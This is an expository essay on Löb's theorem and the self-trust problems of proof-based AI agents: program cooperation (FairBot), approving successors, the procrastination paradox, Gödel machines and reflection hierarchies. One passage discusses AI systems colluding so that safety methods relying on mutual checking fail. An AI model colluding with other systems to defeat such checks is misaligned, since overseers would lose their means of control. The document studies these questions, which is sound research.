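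The reply is correct about the logic. S5 is consistent because it has a model with a single possible world, in which the agent knows exactly what is true. In that model, G ↔ ¬KG is equivalent to G ↔ ¬G, so no sentence G satisfies it. The contradictions appear only when someone adds such an equivalence as an axiom.

Ahrenbach answers that a logic without self-referring sentences does not suit humanlike agents, and that modal logicians already use some such sentences. For example, they characterise common knowledge by a circular equivalence: φ is common knowledge exactly if φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. This example gives his answer little support, because the circular part of the equivalence is not negated and S5 remains consistent when common knowledge is added. The sentences that cause the contradictions, such as "I do not know this", depend on a negation, or on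 "if" in the case of ψ.

A better argument against the reply is that an embedded agent has to describe its own program. The button machine has arithmetic and such a description, so it can define "my program accepts the sentence with code x" as a formula. This formula is a predicate even if the designer writes belief as an operator, and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "my program does not accept G". If the designer also includes an operator B and the machine can prove that B agrees with this predicate, then G ↔ ¬BG follows. An operator is also too weak to express some things the machine needs, such as "everything yesterday's version believed is true", which generalises over sentences and so requires names for them. Operators therefore protect an agent only if it does not reason about how its own beliefs come about.

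### When knowing that a proof exists is not enough

Weaver describes four situations in which this lack of self-trust prevents a machine M from acting. He adapts most of them from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. M reasons in S and is permitted to perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A.

In the case of naturalistic trust, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S and reports any it finds. If the assistant reports a proof of A, M can conclude □A but not A. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

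Reflective trust concerns M's own proofs. M may have a short argument that a proof of A exists, and even a method that is certain to produce it, but the proof may be too long for M ever to write out. In that case, M again has □A but cannot act on it.

Both problems disappear if the designer lets □A permit any action that A permits. M can then act on □A without deriving A. Judged from outside the system, this is safe, because if S is sound and proves □A, then A has a proof and is true.

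Reflectively coherent trust is harder. Suppose the licence requires ∀n A(n), for example "on no day does the new program damage the button". M may be able to show that each instance has a proof, ∀n □⌜A(n̄)⌝, without being able to prove the general statement. The wider licence accepts □∀n A(n), which requires a single proof for all n, so it does not help. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory S could always pass from the first of these formulas to ∀n A(n). Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA can do so, provided a computer can list its axioms:

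1. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S".
2. For any n that is not such a code, a finite calculation proves A(n̄).
3. For any n that is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including A(n̄).
4. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves ∀n □⌜A(n̄)⌝.
5. If S could pass from there to ∀n A(n), it would prove its own consistency.

The designer could also add ∀n □⌜A(n̄)⌝ to the licence, and this would again be safe if S is sound. But M may then prove a statement of another form. With disjunctive trust, M proves A ∨ □A, "either A is true or A has a proof". Each alternative would permit the action, but M may be unable to prove either one. Extending the licence to □□A, □□□A and so on doesn't help, because M may be unable to prove any of these.

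The disjunction causes no difficulty when A asserts only that some number passes a finite check. S then proves A → □A, so the disjunction reduces to □A, which the wider licence covers. Done(9) is a condition of this kind, but "on no day does the new program damage the button" is not.

Weaver also considers two broader changes. The first is to add a truth predicate, which would let M argue that A is true in either case. But the proof that M expects to exist may itself use the truth predicate, and by Löb's theorem no consistent extension of S can trust all of its own proofs. The second is to ignore □, so that M treats "A has a proof" as if it were A. This can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that it is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1", which becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" when the references to proof are removed. Weaver's own remedy uses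 a predicate for what an agent has the right to assert.

### Cooperation by proof

In all these cases, Löb's theorem prevents an agent from drawing a conclusion it would like to draw, but the theorem can also support a conclusion that seems impossible to reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Critch uses, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

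| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players can also be programs that read each other's source code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can achieve mutual cooperation, but it defects if the opponent's code contains even one extra comment. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues introduced FairBot, which does not depend on such details. It cooperates if and only if it finds a proof, say in PA, that its opponent cooperates with it.

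When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program seems to wait for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both programs to search without finding a proof and then defect. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a short proof that they cooperate. Let φ be "both programs cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, which makes φ true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.

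PA can prove this instance of the reflection principle without assuming its own soundness, because the programs respond to a proof of φ by making φ true. The same argument does not apply to the button machine and a sentence like Done(9), because nothing in the machine's program makes it press the button in response to a proof that it will. Soundness still matters for FairBot, because if PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. To do so, it would need a proof of a false statement.

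The argument leads to cooperation only because FairBot is built to cooperate when it finds a proof. Suppose a program instead defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. This program looks more generous than FairBot, but by the same reasoning, two copies of it prove that they both defect, and therefore defect.

A simpler route to cooperation uses a result known as Payor's lemma, which *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* credits Andrew Critch with suggesting for this purpose. The lemma is that if S proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then S proves φ. Its proof takes three steps:

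1. Since φ implies □φ → φ, necessitation and distribution give □φ → □(□φ → φ). With the assumption, this gives □φ → φ.
2. By necessitation, □(□φ → φ).
3. By the assumption again, φ.

This uses no self-referring sentence and no introspection. The lemma applies when each program cooperates if it can prove "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate".

### Searches with a limit

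A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters, and writes □ₖφ for "φ has such a proof". If k is very small, the program finds no proof and defects. For larger k, Löb's proof has to fit within the limit.

Each step of the proof now adds to its length. Writing the number k takes about log k characters in binary. Combining a proof of χ → θ with a proof of χ adds only a constant number of characters. Introspection adds the most, because S has to prove that a proof of a certain length exists. Let E(a) be enough characters to do this for any proof of length a. Let p(k) be a statement and f(k) a limit that grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. By Critch's theorem, if S proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

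The proof follows Löb's and uses a sentence ψ(k) that means "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Critch chooses g(k) to grow faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The proof of ψ(k) has length proportional to log k, so for large k it fits within g(k) characters and can be verified within f(k). For FairBot, f(k) is k and p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy".

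Critch also proves mutual cooperation between programs that are not copies of each other. The result holds for any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, if both have large enough search limits and search longer when their opponent's code is longer. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), names theorem provers and formal verification software as systems to which the bounded theorem applies.

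Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since verified this theory in the proof assistant Lean. They are partly interested in preventing cooperation, because some safety methods rely on AI systems checking each other and fail if the systems collude. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, and Lean checked every theorem.

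Critch had assumed that E(a) is proportional to a. Duclaux and colleagues prove, for a specific extension of PA, that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough, because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k. But k stays above (log₂ k)¹⁶ only once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸. The proof therefore shows that limited programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, but not that they do so at any limit a computer could reach. The true threshold may be much lower. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a table of the smallest limits at which two simple programs cooperate.

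The formal treatment also corrected and extended earlier results. One program in the literature defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, this program defects against every opponent, whereas an example published in 2022 had it cooperating with a program that always cooperates. If there were a proof that the program defects, the conditional would follow because "I cooperate" would be false. The program would then find a proof of the conditional and defect. By Löb's theorem, it does defect.

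They also show that FairBot defects against its mirror image for every limit k. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always make opposite choices against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must be the one that defects.

Some pairings remain undecided because one program has to prove that another program's search fails. Suppose FairBot faces a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is one particular other program. That search fails, so the opponent cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove this, which takes a proof of at most k characters that a certain false sentence has no proof of at most k characters. From such a proof, the system could show in about k characters that it has no contradiction of about that length. The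 system can prove this for any fixed length by checking finitely many cases, but whether a proof that short exists is an open problem. Without a length limit, FairBot would have to prove that the opponent's search never succeeds, and PA cannot prove this because it would then also prove its own consistency.

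## Approving a successor that reasons in the same way

FairBot only has to work out what one opponent does in one game, but the button machine has to decide whether to hand control to a program whose later decisions it cannot work out in advance. Fallenstein and Soares analyse this decision in a model where the agent acts only once, and that action includes choosing what to become.

### The suggester and the verifier

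The model has a finite set O of observations and a finite set A of actions. The agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. As described earlier, it knows the expected utility EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1, only through a definition in set theory. A policy is a function that assigns an action to each observation. The agent's own policy has three components:

- The fallback policy f is a program that supplies a default action f(o).
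- The suggester is a capable program that nobody fully trusts. Given o, it returns either an error or an action a with a supposed proof, in a theory S such as ZFC, of the "target theorem" EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes f(o).

The designers can pick a very cautious fallback. Fallenstein and Soares mention "do nothing", which solves no important problem but is unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester is meant to find something better.

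### What the agent has to prove

Suppose that action a would leave the agent with a new policy π′. Its next observation is then o′ with probability P′(o′), and EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility of taking action a′ after observing o′. The model also allows the boundary between agent and environment to break down, so that the agent no longer observes and acts in the usual way. This happens with probability P′(∗) and has expected utility EU′∗.

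The new policy again has a suggester, a verifier and a fallback f′, and its verifier accepts proofs in a theory S′. The agent can prove the target theorem for a if S proves three statements:

- Action a installs π′, and its value is whatever π′ achieves: EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where the sum runs over all o′.
- Installing the successor and then always following its fallback would be at least as good as the present default: P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
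- The successor never does worse than its own fallback: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for every o′.

For example, suppose the present default is worth 0.5. After action a, the boundary breaks down with probability 0.1, an outcome worth 0.2. Otherwise the agent observes x (probability 0.5) or y (probability 0.4), and the new fallback is worth 0.6 after x and 0.5 after y. Following the new fallback throughout is worth 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.52, which is more than 0.5. If the successor finds an action worth 0.8 after x, the true value of installing it is 0.62. The present agent only has to know that whatever the successor does after x is worth at least 0.6, and doesn't have to foresee the better action.

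That knowledge depends on how the successor reasons. The designers showed by a short argument that the present agent never does worse than its fallback, and the agent tries to repeat that argument in S for its successor. Let φ(o′, a′) be the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)), and let □′ stand for provability in S′.

1. Take any o′, and let a′ be the action π′(o′). From the successor's source code, S proves that either a′ is the fallback action f′(o′) or the successor has found a proof of the inequality, so that □′⌜φ(ō′, ā′)⌝.
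2. If a′ is the fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are equal.
3. If the successor has found a proof, S must pass from □′⌜φ(ō′, ā′)⌝ to φ(o′, a′). For this it needs the reflection principle for S′: ∀o′ ∀a′ (□′⌜φ(ō′, ā′)⌝ → φ(o′, a′)).
4. Either way φ(o′, a′) holds, so the successor does at least as well as its fallback.

Only step 3 requires trust. The reflection principle covers all observations and actions at once, so the agent satisfies the Vingean principle by never having to work out which action the successor will take. Weaver points out that delegation is harder than relying on an assistant that reports a proof, because the agent must vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make.

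### One theory for both

An agent that makes small improvements to itself will usually want to keep its theory, so that S′ = S. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory S that extends ZFC and has its own reflection principle among its axioms. An agent using this theory can complete the proof and approve its successor, but S is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Restricting the principle to comparisons of utility does not help. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. In the example above, S would prove this of an action worth 0.1 after x, although the fallback is worth 0.6, and the successor's verifier would accept the proof.

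If the agent and its successor both use ZFC, step 3 fails, because ZFC does not prove the reflection principle for itself. The suggester then has no valid proof to offer along these lines, so the agent stays with its default even if the proposed successor differs from it only in searching for proofs faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. The agent can still approve a program that simply follows f′, since ZFC can prove that the program does as well as f′. The obstacle arises when the only reason to approve a successor is that it will act on proofs in ZFC.

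### The button machine in numbers

The button machine makes the same observation every day, so the observation can be left out. It has two actions, press and wait, and its fallback is to press. Let s be the action its program takes. Fallenstein and Soares set

EU(press) = 1 and EU(wait) = EU(s),

because waiting leaves the program unchanged and tomorrow's machine will also do s. Installing the successor and following its fallback means pressing tomorrow, which is worth 1, the same as pressing today. To justify waiting, the machine therefore needs only a proof that EU(wait) ≥ 1.

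Suppose its theory S includes the reflection principle for S. The proof is then short:

1. By the design of the program, either s is "press" or S proves EU(s) ≥ 1.
2. If s is "press", then EU(s) = 1.
3. If S proves EU(s) ≥ 1, then EU(s) ≥ 1 by reflection.
4. So EU(s) ≥ 1 in both cases, and EU(wait) = EU(s) ≥ 1.

A competent suggester finds this proof, the verifier finds no mistake in it, and the machine waits. The same thing happens every day, so the machine ends up with 0 even though it proves each day that waiting is worth at least 1.

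Once s is "wait", the definition of EU(wait) reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true of any number. The 0 comes from the task description, where never pressing is worth nothing, and the 1 comes from step 3. In the discussion under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter compares the flaw to a recursion with no base case, since each day's conclusion depends on the next day's.

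Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do a piece of work later. The case is informative even though S is inconsistent and can therefore prove anything, because the argument for waiting uses only trust in tomorrow's reasoning, not a contradiction. An agent that knew no formal logic could follow the argument in words, and some consistent theories also support it.

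A machine that uses ZFC cannot take step 3. If ZFC is sound, the suggester cannot supply a valid proof by any other route either, because the machine would then wait every day, waiting would be worth 0, and ZFC would have proved something false. So the machine presses on day 0 and gets 1. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

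The solution has a drawback. A machine that presses today would also press tomorrow if it had waited, so one day's delay would have been harmless. ZFC can prove this once the suggester has failed, because a record of the run shows that s is "press", which implies EU(wait) = 1. But that proof exists only because the suggester did not return a proof for waiting. If it had, s would be "wait", and the reasoning from the record would no longer apply.

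The obstacle also leads to a press only because pressing is the fallback. If the designers had made waiting the fallback and the suggester returned only errors, a machine using ZFC would wait forever too.

### Using the case as a test

Designers can now test any proposed repair on two tasks. The repair should let the agent approve a faster copy of itself, and it should ensure that the button gets pressed on some day. ZFC fails the first task, and a theory with its own reflection principle fails the second.

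Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle. The procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form in this system, and it also arises with reflective oracles. Suppose each version of the agent presses the button if the oracle gives a later press a probability below 1, and may do anything otherwise. The oracle's only consistent answer is that a later press has probability 1 on every day. No version then has to press the button, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none does.

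Some readers doubt that the test matters, since nobody can pass a task on for ever in a finite world. A milder response is to reduce the value of a press by, say, a tenth for each day of delay. Pressing tomorrow is then worth only 0.9, so installing the successor and following its fallback is worse than pressing today, and the argument for waiting fails before it reaches the reflection step. Benja Fallenstein makes a similar suggestion for reflective oracles, which is to restrict the agent to utility functions on which sufficiently late actions have little effect and look for a proof that it then acts well. But this changes what the agent wants, and a participant in the same discussion asks whether a wonderful civilisation that ends after some number of steps could ever be almost as good as one that continues indefinitely. The case for keeping the original test is that a person sees at once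 what the machine has to do, so a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete, even if the situation never arises.

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes a similar puzzle without proof-based agents. A sender has to pass one bit of information to a receiver. It sends the bit unless it believes that the receiver would eventually learn it even if the sender skipped this round. A sender that expects to send the bit later could therefore keep skipping rounds. One solution in the paper is for the sender to assume that if it does not send the bit now, it never will. If the button machine makes the same assumption about pressing, waiting is worth 0, so it presses. But the machine then no longer relies on its successor at all, so this is a poor solution for an agent that needs to delegate.

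Some repairs pass on both tasks and still seem unsatisfactory. Participants in a MIRI workshop therefore discussed stricter tests, which *Vingean reflection* describes:

- An agent sees an exact copy of itself take some action in the same situation. It knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe. Can it save time by doing the same?
- An agent runs out of memory and writes a theorem in a notebook. A week later it can infer from the entry that it once had a proof. Can it use the theorem without proving it again?
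- An agent with a strict safety requirement cannot prove that it will be safe in future, so the requirement favours destroying or replacing itself. Can it approve carrying on exactly as it is?

The copying test needs a restriction because, as a commenter objected, someone could tell the agent "you are about to do a", and the agent might conclude that a must be safe and do it, whatever a was. The post now requires the copy to have reached its decision without imitating anyone, or at least the chain of imitation to end somewhere. Without that condition, copying would lack a base case, as the argument for waiting does.

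### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A decade before this work, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a more detailed design of the same kind. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its rewards and costs, and what its designers assume about the environment. The search produces possible rewrites together with proofs, and a rewrite may replace any software, including the proof search. The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved that switching at a stated time yields more expected utility than not switching then. The theorem includes a time because the machine keeps running while it checks the proof.

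If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching already accounts for every rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove a theorem of global optimality: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for another one. He adds that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, so the machine needs no separate level of reasoning about reasoning.

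Consistency is too weak an assumption for this theorem, which needs soundness. The theorem also leaves open which rewrites the machine can prove useful, and this is where the Löbian obstacle comes in. Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a machine of the same kind. They identify two difficulties:

- To approve another Gödel machine with the same theory, it would have to establish that the theory is consistent, which it cannot do.
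- To show that a rewrite is better than carrying on, it must limit how well carrying on could turn out. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept a faulty proof in favour of what happens to be the best possible policy. The machine cannot exclude this, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

Schmidhuber also allows a version in which a rewrite only has to be "at least as good" as leaving the machine unchanged. The second difficulty remains, because the rewrite would still have to match the best possible policy in case the unchanged machine found it by chance.

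These objections do not apply to some of Schmidhuber's examples. In one, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, but the machine's initial program starts with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The proof does not rely on any future reasoning, because the new program's behaviour is completely predictable and nothing could earn more. Schmidhuber also expects it to be easy to justify doubling the speed of part of the proof search, but that justification requires the machine to trust its theory. A faster search brings forward the rewrites that the old search would have approved, which is an improvement only if those rewrites are good.

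Schmidhuber is not troubled by such limits, because he thinks humans can't do much either when a rewrite cannot be proved useful. The suggester–verifier model counts against this view, because its designers can justify a successor that uses the same theory, while the machine cannot.

### Systems that do not act on proofs

Proofs about the world outside the agent are only as reliable as their premises. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proof-based agents in general must assume probabilities for their observations and for the reliability of their own memory, and that these assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

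Fallenstein and Soares still start from proofs, for two reasons. They expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in a property of a later version's code. They also expect many of the difficulties to reappear in systems that don't use proofs.

The evidence on their first reason is mixed. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and keep the changes that score well on programming benchmarks, without using proofs. They also find that an agent's score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so these agents also face the problem of judging a successor by more than its immediate results.

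Amin has built proof-checked self-modification on a smaller scale, using a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A program in the tower can change the rules that run it if the change comes with a proof in Lean. One accepted change makes a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) yields 24 while (+ 1 2) still yields 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that it preserves existing behaviour. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only with approval from one level up. Each proof concerns a particular change that is already written down, so the design can work without relying on proofs that the modified system has yet to find, the step that causes the Löbian obstacle.

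Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe an attempt to implement the suggester–verifier agent in Botworld, a grid world whose robots can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. The work built on a tool from Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) for verifying systems that can replace themselves, including the replacement mechanism. The suggester's proofs had to contain a complete copy of Botworld, and the tool's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had proved only part of the agent correct, and estimated that finishing it would take 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 for the software it depended on. Language models that write formal proofs have since greatly reduced the effort such work takes, as the formal treatment of FairBot shows.

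An agent that reasons without proofs may escape the Löbian obstacle and still fall into the procrastination paradox, putting off pressing the button for ever. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes programs that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs and revise their estimates when they receive new arguments. Such a program would trust itself if it revised its estimate on learning that a good argument for some conclusion exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, and the paper presents such self-trust as plausible. The procrastination paradox requires only that an agent trust its successors enough, and it has already appeared in the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues.

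Designers could also avoid the question by limiting what the agent can change. Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, so that a new component may think but not act. A reader commenting on *seeking collaborators* similarly favours research that assumes a learning algorithm with a fixed top level, within which the system can still become very powerful. The reader thinks the Löbian obstacle matters, however, for a system that improves itself without limit up to superintelligence, since it would eventually have to replace the fixed part as well.

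## Repairs for agents that rely on proof

Designers who want agents to keep relying on proof despite the Löbian obstacle have to give the successor a different theory or weaken what the agent concludes from a proof.

### Counting down from seven

The simplest repair, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed in 2013, uses a chain of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ together with the reflection principle for Tₙ:

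∀k (□ₙ⌜φ(k̄)⌝ → φ(k)), for every formula φ,

where □ₙ stands for provability in Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in ZFC and faces the Löbian obstacle again. Fallenstein and Soares point out that all these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. What the theories prove about programs is then also true.

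Suppose the button machine starts in T₇ and moves down one level each day it waits. On day 6 it reasons in T₁ and knows that the next version will either press or have a ZFC proof of a later press. T₁ trusts ZFC, so the machine may wait. On day 7 it reasons in ZFC, cannot justify waiting, and presses. The repair therefore passes the button test, delaying the press by at most seven days.

Starting from a higher level, even an infinite one, only postpones the end of the descent, as in Tarski's hierarchy of languages. Each successor also proves less than its predecessor. For example, an agent that steps down to PA from PA with its reflection principle added can no longer prove that every strategy wins the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new ones after each cut. For each height, PA proves that every strategy beats all hydras of that height, but it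 does not prove this for all heights at once. The stronger theory does, because PA can prove that it has a proof for each height.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

Logicians have mostly studied such chains in the upward direction. Alan Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 started from a theory such as PA and repeatedly added the reflection principles for all earlier theories, taking unions at infinite levels. They showed that such progressions prove every true sentence of arithmetic, though *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) says this holds only "in a rather technical sense". The result gives no method for finding truths, because an infinite level can be described in many ways and they chose the description to suit the sentence being proved.

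How far a reasoner can extend its theory also depends on how it expresses soundness. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) compares progressions of theories that start from PA and may use a level only after justifying it at an earlier one. If soundness is expressed by a reflection principle stated formula by formula, the progressions prove the same arithmetic as the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy. If it is expressed with a truth predicate, in the single sentence "everything provable is true", they match all levels below Γ₀, an infinite ordinal far larger than ε₀.

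### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

The step from T₀ to T₁ is not a deduction in T₀, so it needs some other justification. According to the implicit commitment thesis, accepting a theory commits a person to accepting that it is sound. Rejecting the thesis seems to allow a person to accept all of PA's axioms while doubting that PA is consistent, which many philosophers consider irrational. But *Reflecting on believability* still counts justifying the step among the fundamental problems in the epistemology of mathematics.

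Walter Dean argued in 2015 that some people have coherent reasons for accepting a theory without accepting anything beyond it. His main example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly the truths that one can see from the concept of a natural number alone. Colclough (2024) explains in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* that a person with this view may well believe that PA is consistent. The grounds for that belief involve concepts from outside arithmetic, so accepting PA does not supply them.

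Another objection is that the thesis may commit people to a contradiction. The earlier theory in which a press comes on some day, but not on day 0, day 1 or any other particular day, is consistent. It can prove that each sentence "no press comes on day n" is one of its axioms, so adding its reflection principle yields "no press comes on any day", which contradicts the axiom that a press comes on some day. Halbach gives an example of this form and concludes that, if the thesis is correct, one should check that both a theory and the whole progression built on it are consistent. He does not limit the thesis to sound theories, because people must be able to tell whether it applies to their theory.

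Some philosophers look for a commitment weak enough to be compatible with Isaacson's view. Nicolai and Piazza (2019) divide the commitment into a fixed core, which includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true, and a part that varies with a person's reasons for accepting the theory. The core uses a truth predicate but proves nothing new in the theory's original language. Colclough builds on this to reconcile the commitment with Isaacson's view, because the commitment may concern statements outside the language of PA, while Isaacson's view excludes only new statements within it. *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) reaches a stronger conclusion, since its axioms for the minimal commitments already entail the reflection principle. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* examines what a person is committed to when they use the Kripke–Feferman theory of truth only as an instrument,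 which is a weaker attitude than accepting it.

Halbach doubts that anyone can skip proving soundness. He notes that such proofs are not trivial and that logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating their rules of inference. This matters to designers, who have to decide which reflection principles to build into an agent.

Even if the thesis is correct, it does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Suppose designers build an agent that adds the reflection principle for its theory S whenever it accepts S. The agent then reasons in a stronger theory S₁ and can approve a successor that stays with S. But an exact copy of the agent would also reason in S₁ or something stronger, and the agent cannot approve that copy, because relying on proof lets it approve only successors that reason in weaker theories than its own.

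### A chain without a bottom

For an unlimited number of rewrites, the chain must go down forever, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂ and so on. One could try to define Tₙ as PA plus the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits this circular definition. But these theories are inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. T₀ can prove this and trusts T₁, so it also trusts itself.

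Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by attaching a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) mean "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The added axioms of Tₙ are now

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), and likewise for formulas with variables.

For any particular n, PA can verify ψ(n) by inspecting n, so Tₙ fully trusts Tₙ₊₁. But moving an arbitrary proof up one level now requires ψ(n) for every n, which is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, and T₀ cannot prove that. T₀ instead proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, because otherwise it would trust itself. Each theory in the chain is consistent but proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. Albert Visser constructed a similar chain, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reproduces it with a new proof.

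The button machine fails with such a chain. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, the argument of the procrastination paradox lets the machine wait on every day n. The theories prove, falsely, that some number k codes a contradiction in ZFC. If one did, the machine's trust would end on day k and it would press the button, so the plan looks reasonable according to the theories. No such k exists, so the machine never presses the button, even though every theory in the chain is consistent.

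### Trusting a successor about safety

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a weaker chain from joint work with Paul Christiano. Each theory has one axiom beyond those of PA:

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)),

where Con(Tₙ₊₁) means that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Again PA can verify ψ(n) for each particular n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The proof that the theories themselves are consistent assumes only that ZFC is:

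1. Reason in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, and Tₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
2. It follows that Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
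4. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this by checking the contradiction, so by step 3 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.
5. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could verify that too, and would contradict its own theorem Con(Tₙ₊₁). So the consistency of T₀ carries over to T₁, T₂ and all the rest.

The theories are also sound, since the only axiom they add to PA is true.

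If an agent's theory Tₙ proves that its successor's theory Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the agent can trust Tₙ₊₁ about statements of the form "for all k, a checkable property holds of k". Take the statement "the world is not destroyed on any day", and suppose a computer can check each day. If the statement is false, the world is destroyed on some day, and Tₙ₊₁ can prove this by calculating what happens up to that day. If Tₙ₊₁ also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in Tₙ, so Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves the statement, the statement is true.

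"The button is eventually pressed" has the form "for some k, a checkable property holds of k". If it is false, no finite calculation can refute it, because after any number of days without a press, more days remain. A consistent theory can therefore prove the statement even when it is false, so Tₙ cannot use the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ to show that a press proved in Tₙ₊₁ will happen. The button machine cannot justify waiting by trusting its successor, so it presses the button on day 0.

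An agent with a suitable safety goal can approve an endless series of successors. Each successor's theory, Tₙ₊₁, is slightly weaker than its predecessor's, Tₙ, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. But logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals, which cannot decrease for ever, so by this measure the loss stops after finitely many steps. A less obvious limitation is that PA cannot prove the general statement "every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent". An agent can approve its own successor, but the assurance that this can continue indefinitely comes from outside the agent.

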